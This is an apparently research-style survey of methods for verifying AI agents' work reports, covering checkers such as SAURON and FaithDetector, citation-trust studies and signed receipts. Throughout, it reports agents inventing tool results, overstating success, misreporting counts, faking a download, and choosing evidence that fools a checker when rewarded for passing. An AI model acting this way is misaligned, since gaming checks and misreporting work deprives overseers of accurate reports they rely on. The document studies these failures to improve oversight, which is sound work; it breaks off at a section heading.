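Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 episodes in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant. People had judged 2,586 criteria and found about 30% unmet. The main measure was F1, which uses the same formula as the combined score for work reports, *2PR/(P + R)*. Here *P* is the share of criteria marked unmet that were unmet, and *R* is the share of all unmet criteria that the checker found. A perfect checker scores 1, while one that marked every criterion unmet would score about 0.46.

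The table shows F1 scores when every checker used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Process criteria concern how the agent worked, and outcome criteria concern what it produced.

| Checker | What it could inspect | All criteria | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Trace and final state | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
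| Autorubric | The agent's response alone | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Trace and final state | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Autorubric read the trace in the banking comparison, but here it read only the agent's response and never scored above 0.70 across eight models. Even with access to both sources, Agent-as-a-Judge, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, wrongly marked 1,093 criteria as unmet.

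Gandalf's score of 0.90 on process criteria is surprisingly high for a checker that can't see the trace. Some actions leave evidence in the final state. For others, Gandalf may have inferred the answer from the agent's response, which works only if the agent reports its actions honestly.

To test this, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in other episodes. They made 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version of the same episode. The faults were of 13 kinds, such as deleting a tool call, adding a claim about something the agent never did, or changing a saved value. SAURON gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty versions and a false alarm on 2% of the clean ones. Gandalf gave the right verdict on 52% and a false alarm on 43%. With the full trace, it improved to 74% right verdicts and 7% false alarms. But when the planted fault was a conflict between the saved state and the agent's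 account, it still flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, even though it had both sources to compare.

SAURON was weakest on faults in the order of events. Autorubric, when it had the full trace, got all of those right.

Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. SAURON also searched 148 traces from other agents in which people had marked 841 errors of 21 types. In the 117 traces from general research questions, it found 73% of the marked places on average, but both the place and the type of error only 44% of the time. In the 31 coding traces, it found 43% of the places, and both place and type 10% of the time. SAURON still did better than Gandalf and the benchmark's own judge. These traces came without a final state, so SAURON couldn't use half of its method.

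The 0.96 therefore applies to one agent doing one kind of work. Gandalf scored 0.955 on Dücker and colleagues' personal tasks but 0.864 on their banking tasks, using a different model. SAURON might also score lower on large spreadsheets. Nobody has yet tested SAURON against an agent trained to fool it.

### Where the accuracy comes from, and the 65 disagreements

Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SAURON one at a time and measured F1 on 860 decisions.

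| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 |
| No separate check of claims | −0.03 |
| No check of claims that need interpretation | −0.03 |
| A language model checks exact values instead of software | None |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 |
| The whole trace at once instead of limited queries | +0.01 |

Access to the trace matters most, although this set of decisions inflates its importance. Of the 860 decisions, 354 came from episodes with planted faults, and many of those faults are visible only in the trace.

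Checking claims separately adds 0.03, all of it from claims that need interpretation. This is a modest gain for the central idea of the design. However, the drop from 0.96 to 0.93 without the check is a large relative increase in errors, and the check may help more with a weaker investigator. Limited queries are slightly less accurate than reading the whole trace at once, which cost three times as much.

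SAURON's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and the researchers read every case. In 48 of them, SAURON was stricter than the human judges. One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The human judges accepted "May 22", but SAURON marked the criterion unmet because the year was missing. In six other cases, SAURON was too lenient. For example, it accepted a report that listed two debt payments of $1,470 and $570, although the criterion required the report to state the total of $2,040.

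Only three of the 65 disagreements were about the evidence. In two, SAURON ran out of budget, and in the third it accepted a milestone labelled "LLC filed" as proof that someone had filed the company's papers. On tasks like these, clearer criteria would probably help more than better searching.

### FaithDetector

SAURON needs someone to write the criteria, whereas FaithDetector, a checker from Yang and colleagues, starts from the report itself. It receives the complete report and the records of everything that happened before it, but not the user's later complaints. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict, checks each one against them, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence and a reason. Yang and colleagues' categories of reporting error guide what it looks for.

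The baseline was the same model, given the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It could also read and search the records. The test covered 2,356 human-labelled claims in 409 reports from real coding sessions.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

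The baseline, a strong model given a plain request, missed two out of five unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed about one in eight. In one session, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the saved code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, but the baseline found nothing clearly wrong with the summary.

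FaithDetector's advantage over the baseline may not come entirely from the categories. FaithDetector has to go through the claims and judge them, whereas the baseline can stop after finding a few problems. Comparing it with a baseline that had to judge every claim would be a fairer test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, and that the human labels and the detector may share some errors.

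FaithDetector's typical false alarm occurs when it requires one more observation than people would. In one session, an agent ran `npm install`, a command that installs software packages, and reported that this had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The records showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded. The command normally creates this file, so the human labellers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A checker with access to the final state could have looked in the folder to see whether the file was there.

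### Recomputing the right answer

Some tasks allow a stricter check that doesn't use a language model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a validator that works out what the agent should have done and compares the trace with it. The tasks used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same request, so the validator can run the correct calls itself.

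Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Mumbai. The validator runs up to four tests, and the agent has to pass all that apply.

- The agent ran the required tool.
- It ran the tool with the right details, in this case the right city.
- If the task involved changing something, such as creating an event, exactly the right changes took place.
- The answer contains every required value, and each value matches what the correct call returns.

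Gurram compared this with two common scoring methods. One looks for words from a reference text in the agent's answer. The other takes a majority vote of three language models that compare the answer with the same reference text. The table shows the share of answers each method accepted for four models, on the same 306 traces per model.

| Model | Text matching | Three language models | Validator |
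|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash usually wrote its answer without running any tool. The reference texts only described the task, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an invented temperature could pass the text match if the answer mentioned Mumbai.

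The choice of method also changed the result of an experiment. Gurram replaced one detail in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and compared 1,085 of these runs with normal runs of the same tasks. The share of wrong answers rose by 22 percentage points when measured with the validator and by 2.5 points when measured with the three language models, but fell by 3.2 points when measured with text matching. Text matching can miss these errors because an answer about the wrong city still contains many of the expected words.

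Human judges made similar mistakes when they had only the task descriptions. On 85 traces, the validator disagreed with the majority of three judges 18 times. Gurram compared these 18 cases with the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 and the judges in none. The other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

The language models never saw the tool results and would probably have done better with them, so the experiment isn't quite a fair comparison between rules and language models. It does show that neither people nor models can judge an answer from a description of the question.

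An engineer can build a validator like this under three conditions. The tools have to return the same result when rerun, or the system has to keep a trustworthy record of what they returned. The request has to be specific enough to determine the correct calls. The answer has to contain details software can compare, such as numbers, names or dates. Gurram excluded general-knowledge questions, requests with dates like "tomorrow", and appointments with no named doctor. The validator also checks for particular tool calls, so an agent that found the right answer using different calls could fail.

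The answer key needs checking too. In 360 of 945 tasks, the calls the benchmark stored as correct contradicted the user's request, so Gurram's software worked out the correct calls from the request, using a separate rule for each of 38 kinds of task. This is practical for a benchmark but not for the varied requests people give agents at work.

Software can directly check many claims in the shop's report. It can rerun the 312 tests on version 42, count the skipped ones, and query each server for its version. It can't directly check the claim that a slow network caused the double charge, so that claim needs a checker that can weigh evidence.

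### Following the agent's links or searching independently

Both SAURON and FaithDetector look for their own evidence. If an agent has already linked each claim to an artifact, a checker could save effort by opening those links. In *SmartSnap* (2025), the agent chooses a small set of evidence for its checker. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, the agent creates it. For instance, after installing a browser extension, it looks for the new icon in the toolbar.

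Requiring an agent to link its claims to evidence makes good use of its knowledge of where that evidence is. Independent checkers can waste a lot of effort finding the right place to look. In *VeriCUA*'s 33 cases, only 47.6% of the checks GPT-5.4 requested targeted evidence relevant to the outcome, compared with 61.9% for a small model trained for the job.

An agent that chooses the evidence can influence the verdict even if every artifact is genuine. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) tested this with simulated physical data in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*. A fixed checker had to decide which terms belonged in the equation behind the data, or whether the list of candidate terms was incomplete. It saw only a numerical summary of the data, chosen from twelve permitted summaries. Some were so coarse that a complete list looked incomplete.

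| How the summary was chosen | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever earned the highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| The same detailed summary every time | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| Four summaries had to agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |

The score rewarded decisive verdicts and gave the most points for confident rejections. Nobody altered the data or the checker, so an integrity check would have found nothing wrong in any of the 1,500 cases.

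Language models behaved similarly when given an incentive. Claude Opus 4.8 chose summaries that led to wrong verdicts in 2 of 180 cases when told to be accurate, and in 174 when told to maximise the score. An agent whose reward depends on passing a check has a similar incentive to pick favourable evidence.

A fixed detailed summary can work better than requiring agreement. On a second set of 900 cases, the summary led to the right verdict every time, while the agreement rule left 255 undecided. When someone knows in advance what good evidence looks like, it seems better to specify that evidence before the agent starts.

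Checking links also can't uncover what a report leaves out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that look for important decisions the user may not know about. In one example, an agent measuring a model's accuracy replaced exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, which changed what the score meant. If the report doesn't mention the change, there is no claim to link. Sun and colleagues' software groups related evidence from the code or the trace and keeps a pointer to each original. With it, most of the eight models tested became better at finding such decisions and the evidence for them.

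The two approaches work well together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extracts claims from a finished run, turns them into checks and carries them out. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best language-model judge in the comparison. In one case, the benchmark had accepted a program that broke the task's stated conditions, and the system produced a test that anyone could run to confirm the failure.

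SAURON also combines search with links, but the links come from an investigator rather than the agent under review. The investigator searches freely, then has to give an exact location for everything it finds, and the verifier opens only that location. Links make a claim quick to check, but the agent under review shouldn't be the only one deciding what to link.

None of these studies tested the same checker on the same reports with and without the agent's links, so it isn't clear how much the links would help. Still, a checker should probably open the agent's links first and then search for evidence that could disprove the claim. If a report said "version 42 passed 309 of the shop's 312 tests", the checker would open the linked output and confirm the numbers. Then it would search the trace for failed runs that the report omits and for edits made after the tests, and check which version the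 servers are running.

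## What checking costs and whether people do it

A checker that opens every link and searches for contrary evidence helps only if someone pays for it and acts on what it finds. Machine checking has become cheap, but human checking hasn't, and people mostly don't open citations.

### From half a millisecond to an hour

Linking claims to evidence takes five kinds of work. The harness must record the artifacts, the agent must produce the links, software or a model must check them, someone must investigate false alarms, and someone must read the evidence that matters.

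Recording and integrity checks take almost no time. In Hu and colleagues' tests of joint receipts on small question-answering tasks, saving the record of a run took 0.19 milliseconds, checking its integrity took 0.47, and reloading the saved record and checking it again took 1.31. Rerunning the task took 16.88 seconds, about 36,000 times as long as the integrity check. Recording also had little effect on the agents' work, since 99.92% of final answers were the same with it switched on. In the shop example, rerunning the 312 tests takes four minutes. Rerunning the agent's whole job would take another hour, and the agent might not do the same things again.

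The overhead of producing links is harder to estimate. In Hu and colleagues' overhead test, a receipt added only three tokens to each run, but the claim was just the title of the top search result, so the agent didn't have to look for evidence. An agent that has to find the right lines of a test log for each claim will use more tokens.

Judging whether evidence supports a claim costs money. Sanayei and colleagues ran every checker on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same 100 episodes and 2,586 criteria, and report what each one cost.

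| Checker | Total | Per criterion | Per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | $76.09 | 3 cents | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | $234.78 | 9 cents | $2.35 |
| SAURON | $297.69 | 12 cents | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | $388.25 | 15 cents | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | $2,058 | 80 cents | $20.58 |

Higher cost didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Archipelago cost nearly seven times as much as SAURON and made more mistakes. SAURON is also fairly quick, taking 17 minutes to grade ten episodes one at a time, while Gandalf took 71.

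Twelve cents buys about seven seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. At SAURON's price, checking a typical report with four claims would cost about 46 cents, or half a minute of the engineer's time. The real cost is probably somewhat higher, because SAURON saves money by grouping related criteria, and a short report has fewer to group.

Missing a false claim can cost much more than checking for one. Sorting out the problem took more than 32 minutes of agent time in one in ten of the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues followed. If a false claim wastes ten minutes of the engineer's time, a 46-cent check pays for itself by catching a false claim in about one of every 20 reports. This estimate leaves out the time the engineer spends on false alarms.

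### Why better agents make alarms less reliable

FaithDetector catches 86.98% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 2.24% of faithful ones. Those two rates don't determine how often an alarm is right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are unfaithful. If *p* is the base rate, *r* is the share of unfaithful claims the detector catches and *f* is the share of faithful claims it wrongly flags, then

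*share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))*.

The table applies this to 10,000 claims.

| Unfaithful claims | Caught | Missed | Faithful claims flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one in five) | 1,740 | 260 | 179 | 91% |
| 500 (one in 20) | 435 | 65 | 213 | 67% |
| 100 (one in 100) | 87 | 13 | 222 | 28% |

The first row matches the precision that Yang and colleagues measured, because about a fifth of the claims in their test were unfaithful. In the last row, the detector is just as good, but almost three out of four alarms are wrong because the number of unfaithful claims has fallen by a factor of 20 while the number of false alarms has hardly changed.

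So if agents become more honest, the engineer will find that a growing share of the alarms are mistaken, and may start to ignore them. But even the alarms in the last row are useful. An engineer who checked all 309 would find 87 unfaithful claims, or one for every three or four alarms. Reading claims at random would turn up one unfaithful claim in every hundred.

False alarms add up in long reports. A completely accurate report with 40 claims would receive 0.9 false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, about 60% of such reports would have at least one. A team that sent back every report with an alarm would therefore reject most of its accurate long reports.

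The calculation also assumes that both rates stay fixed, but they may change as agents improve, because the unfaithful claims that remain could be subtler and harder to catch. A team could measure both rates on its own agents by checking some flagged and some unflagged claims by hand every month. The unflagged claims are easy to forget, but checking them is the only way to learn what the detector misses.

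### Ten claims at random, or the ones that matter

Suppose the shop's agent writes a longer report with 40 claims, three of them false, and the engineer has time to check ten. If she picks the ten at random, she leaves 30 unchecked. She misses all three false claims only if all three are among those 30. The chance of that is 30/40 for the first false claim, then 29/39 for the second and 28/38 for the third. Her chance of finding at least one is therefore

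*1 − (30 × 29 × 28)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.59*.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one of three false claims | Chance of checking one particular claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| 25 | 95% | 62.5% |

Random checking is a reasonable way to learn whether an agent's reports are generally reliable, especially over many reports, but a poor way to decide whether to release the payment fix. That decision depends on three claims: that pressing "pay" twice now charges the customer once, that the tests ran on version 42, and that all four servers are running it. If one of these is false, a random sample of ten claims has only a 25% chance of including it. Checking all three directly takes less work and is certain to include it.

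However, an agent that could predict which claims the engineer checks could be careless about the others. The engineer may also misjudge which claims matter. For example, a sentence about a changed setting can look minor but explain why the double-payment test passed. A sensible compromise is to check every claim that the decision depends on, plus a few others chosen at random after the agent has finished the report. Finding a false claim among these randomly chosen claims would be a good reason to check the rest.

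Sampling mainly saves human time. At SAURON's price, a machine could check all 40 claims for about $4.60, so there is little reason to have it check only a sample.

### How often people open the sources

Most of the data on whether people look at evidence comes from web search, where opening a source takes one click. The best-known finding is that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to Google results pages with an AI summary. It comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a 2025 analysis of 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing that March. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources.

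They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, examined the same data and found that this difference remained after they accounted for the person searching and the kind of query. Their analysis can't show that the summaries caused the difference. They counted clicks on only the first three sources, and collected the summaries the following month, by which time some may have changed.

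Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. The households visited an outside page in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. As far as the records show, three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. But in many sessions ChatGPT didn't search the web, so there may have been no links to open, and the 5.4% isn't the share of cited answers that people checked.

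Someone looking up a film's release date has little reason to check the source. Two experiments studied situations closer to reviewing a report. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Despite this instruction, the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12% when using ChatGPT, the system whose references they checked most. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references.

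In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants only had to move the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, to be counted as checking it. They checked citations in 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half of the participants who saw citations never checked any.

Scientists have stronger reasons to check sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports click data from *Asta*, a set of AI research tools. Users clicked a link in at least 15% of the reports from its paper-finding tool. For its question-answering tool, the average click-through rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, the reports rated low quality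 should have had the higher rate. Many clicks probably came from people who liked the report and wanted to read further.

The agents may not have opened the pages either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measures how often research agents open the links they cite rather than relying on search results. It tested two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol. Depending on the set of questions, Luna opened 9–19% of the links it cited and Sol opened 16–30%. In 45 of its 65 reports on one set, Luna opened none of them.

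### Citations that raise trust without being read

If people ignored citations entirely, links would be harmless decoration. But people trust an answer more when it has them.

In the largest experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI summaries, randomly adding references for some participants. References raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented references did so as much as genuine ones. References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics (inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of police). The other six included vaccines and gun control.

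Li and Aral also tested highlighting the parts of an answer where the AI had low confidence. This lowered trust, even when the high-confidence parts were highlighted too. That is a problem for work reports, because a reader who responds the same way would trust an agent that attaches a useless link more than one that reports it skipped three tests.

Ding and colleagues found a similar effect with 303 participants, who rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. In their study, relevant citations did earn more trust than random ones. The random citations came from other participants' questions, so anyone who moved the mouse over one would probably see an address unrelated to the answer. When participants had done so, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73, a difference that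 could easily be chance). Checking may therefore remove the undeserved trust, although people who check could be more sceptical to begin with.

*Search Arena* (2025), in which users chose between pairs of answers from AI systems with web search, supports the same conclusion. In a statistical model of those choices, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where a higher number means a stronger preference. Citations that contradicted their claims were not significantly related to users' choices.

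Experts are harder to impress with the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. An answer with more citations than the other was slightly less likely to be chosen, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference. An answer that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to be chosen. In a set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked down answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list.

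Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four language models without the sources. The models favoured a wide range of citations more strongly than the researchers had, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A model judge that can't open citations can still be swayed by how they look.

The engineer in the shop example is an expert on her own payment system, so she may respond more like these researchers than like the general public. That's less likely when the agent's work is outside her field. How people verify also matters. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes participants who trusted a chatbot and either checked nothing or asked the same chatbot to confirm its answer. The engineer would be doing the latter if she asked the agent, "Are you sure all the tests passed?" Other participants stopped at the first source that agreed with the chatbot.

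### What developers look at

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that much of developers' oversight happens before the agent starts. The developers they interviewed restricted what agents could do, wrote standing instructions, and agreed on plans with them. They rarely watched an agent work and relied mostly on a review at the end. In that review, they used several shortcuts, including trusting passing tests.

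Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan and, if it looked right, assumed that the agent had followed it. But an agent writes its plan before doing the work, so the plan can't be evidence of what happened. Some skimmed the summary, the names of changed functions or a diagram that the agent drew on request. One developer who did this compared the agent's stated reasoning with its changes by eye, and was satisfied when they seemed to fit.

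Developers also trusted the agent more in areas they knew less about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had known for about a month. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake.

Some developers checked more carefully. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others reviewed changes to established products closely but let agents run freely on prototypes. Developers checked more when the stakes were higher, as they should when attention is limited.

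Reviewing code line by line is also getting harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) quotes a developer who had gone from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Two of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees also felt they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the participants gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now work for much longer, which makes watching them less practical and the final report more important. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was that a subtle bug would get through review.

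This suggests that evidence should appear where developers already look. They read test results, so the line that reports a pass should also give the version and the number of tests skipped. Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered over references about twice as often as they clicked on them, at least for ChatGPT, so showing the key line of an artifact beside the claim would probably reach more readers than a link to a long log. Links could become one more shortcut if developers leave them unopened and assume that somebody has checked the evidence because it is there.

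### Does a verified quotation help?

A claim should be easier to check when the reader sees an exact quotation that software has already matched to the source. Some of the best-known evidence comes from research on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two language models that had the story each argued for a different answer. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. In both, the models could quote the story. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust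 only verified quotations.

| Judge | No help | One model, with verified quotations | Two opposing models, with verified quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quotations. Going from no help to one model adds arguments and a chance to ask questions as well as quotations. Going from one model to two keeps the quotations and adds an opponent, so verification alone can't explain that improvement.

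Verified quotations didn't protect judges from a one-sided case. With a single adviser, the language-model judges did little better than chance, even though every verified quotation was real. When Khan and colleagues made the single adviser more persuasive, by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing, the judges became less accurate. Making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

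The human judges' mistakes help explain why. In consultancies, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations from a model defending the wrong answer, which had no reason to offer them. In debates, the usual problem was that the model defending the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. In both cases the decisive passage existed and would have passed verification, but nobody had shown it to the judge.

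Khan and colleagues still regard verification as essential to their results. Without it, a model could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and a judge who couldn't read the original could not tell. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adopted the same system for its reading-comprehension debates. Judges were warned not to trust any quotation that software hadn't matched to the original, including text in ordinary quotation marks.

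The stories were only about 7,000 tokens long, and the advisers' only advantage was being able to read them. An agent's trace can be far longer, and a judge may struggle to understand a log entry even after seeing it. The judges were models from 2023 and early 2024, so current models would probably do better. A cleaner test of quotations for work reports would give engineers the same reports with verified quotations, unmarked quotations or no quotations, and count how many true and false claims they accept in each case.

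A quotation can match its source without supporting the claim, and software can help check for this too. When Hu and colleagues added a rule that looks for conflicts between the claim and the passage, the share of unsupported claims that got through fell from 93.75% to 7.3%. The rule let through 9.4% when the kinds of error were new to it.

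## How evidence is invented, misdescribed or selected

An agent can invent evidence, misdescribe it or select it misleadingly, whether deliberately or by mistake, and each needs a different check. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but some misleading evidence passes every test of authenticity. For example, an agent can quote a real passage and leave out the one below it that changes its meaning.

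### Four kinds of false evidence

Suppose the shop's agent claims that all 312 tests pass on version 42. Its evidence could be false in four ways.

| Kind | What the agent did | What would expose it | Does a signature help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record | Wrote test output without running any tests | Looking for the receipt of the test run | Yes, because no valid receipt exists |
| Misreported record | Ran the tests, saw 309 pass and reported 312 | Comparing the report with the output | Partly, because the agent can't alter the output to match |
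| Selected record | Ran the tests five times and linked the only run that passed | A complete list of the runs | No, because the linked run is genuine |
| Weak test | Ran tests that would pass even if the shop still charged customers twice | Examining the tests, or running independent ones | No, because the output is genuine |

A model can't produce a valid signed receipt for a test run that never happened, so signatures stop invented records if somebody checks for the receipt. They also stop an agent from editing the output to match a false report. Software can then compare the numbers in the report with those in the signed output, though it may miss a misleading paraphrase. Signatures don't help detect selectively reported records or weak tests, because in both cases everything the harness signed is true.

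A harness should sign what each tool returns, when the tool returns it, rather than files the agent supplies later. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool doesn't work. The agent makes up the file's contents, saves them to disk and reports a successful download. A link to that file works, and a harness that signed every file in the folder would give it a valid signature. The record of the download attempt would expose the invention by showing that the download failed.

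Misreporting can be as simple as a wrong count. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. Anyone could have found the error by counting the files, with or without a signature.

An agent can also select evidence without knowing what it leaves out. The agent that cut its linter's output down to one line chose the filter before it saw the other lines. To detect this kind of selection, the engineer needs the rest of the record, such as the full output or a list of every test run.

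Weak tests are the hardest to expose, because the record of one can be authentic, complete and accurately described. The engineer needs evidence that the test could have failed, such as a failure on the old version. A test that someone else wrote before the agent started is even better, as long as the harness records any change the agent makes to it.

Invented evidence seems to be a small part of the problem in everyday coding. In Yang and colleagues' study, only 13.3% of the false claims that users caught misreported an observation, a category that includes reports of actions that never happened. Most of the claims overstated success. Signed receipts alone would not disprove most of those claims.

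### Results from tools that never ran

Gurram counted how often agents stated a tool's result without running any tool. Thirteen models did simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tasks, with 50 or 200 runs each. Software classed an answer as invented if it gave a result or claimed an action that needed a tool, but the trace contained no tool output. The rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. Gurram also had a language model judge the runs without a tool call, and it flagged more of them than the software did. The table shows seven of the thirteen models.

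| Model | Runs with no tool call | Invented results, by software | Invented results, by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

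The software missed between a quarter and a third of the cases the language model flagged, so the software's rates are lower bounds. The language model's rates are provisional because no human had checked its labels.

The main cause was a flaw in the harness. After requesting a tool call, a model needed to stop so that the harness could run the tool and return the result. But nothing made the model stop, and it could go on to write a final answer in the same completion (one uninterrupted stretch of generated text). If the harness found a final answer, it ended the run without carrying out the requested call. The user then received whatever temperature or price the model had predicted the tool would return. Across the nine proprietary models, no tool ran in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer together.

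An answer written this way is a prediction of the tool's output, and the model may have been trying to run the tool, so the answer can be explained without an intent to deceive. But the harness doesn't explain everything, because models behaved differently when no tool ran. GPT-4.1-mini gave an invented result in 28 of its 30 runs without a tool call, compared with 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini.

Gurram suggests three repairs: making the model stop after it requests a tool, rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted request, or using native function calling, in which tool requests have their own format. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in the original harness and 93.5% with native function calling.

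These rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the models include GPT-3.5-Turbo and others that their makers replaced long ago, and the test harness withheld the list of details that each tool required. The use of simulated tools seems to be a smaller problem. In a test on 80 other tasks, four OpenAI models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

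A team can use the rate of invented results to test its own harness. If a model invents results in that harness but not in another, the team should fix the harness before blaming the model.

### Tools that run and fail

Sometimes the tool does run but returns nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation across 16 subject areas and eight types of failure. The agent has to call the tool, the tool returns unusable output, and the agent has no other way to find the value, so any definite value in the answer is invented.

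An agent can also be dishonest without inventing a value. Sethi and colleagues sort answers into honest reports of a tool's failure, refusals that give a false reason, hedged answers and fabrications. They gave the human labellers a description of what the tool could do, so that the labellers could catch false reasons, such as an agent saying that a tool didn't cover a certain city when the tool had crashed.

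The most important factor was whether the tool signalled that it had failed. The wording of the framework's instructions also had an effect, and none of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined specified what a model should do after a failure. The researchers then wrote an instruction that cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten, and it worked unchanged in three other frameworks. The instruction also makes the agent output a machine-readable flag, so the harness can alert the user.

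When a tool call fails or returns nothing and the agent invents a value, the call still has a receipt with a valid signature. A checker that confirms only that the agent ran the tool would accept the invented value. The checker also has to compare the value with the tool's output, and not count an empty or failed output as evidence.

An instruction and a clearer error message can change the behaviour so much that this suggests habit and design are important causes. A model may have learned to produce answers that look complete, and may do so unless something in its context indicates that the answer is impossible. But the result doesn't rule out deception, since a model deliberately hiding failures might also stop when told this was forbidden.

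### Accurate tables beside invented explanations

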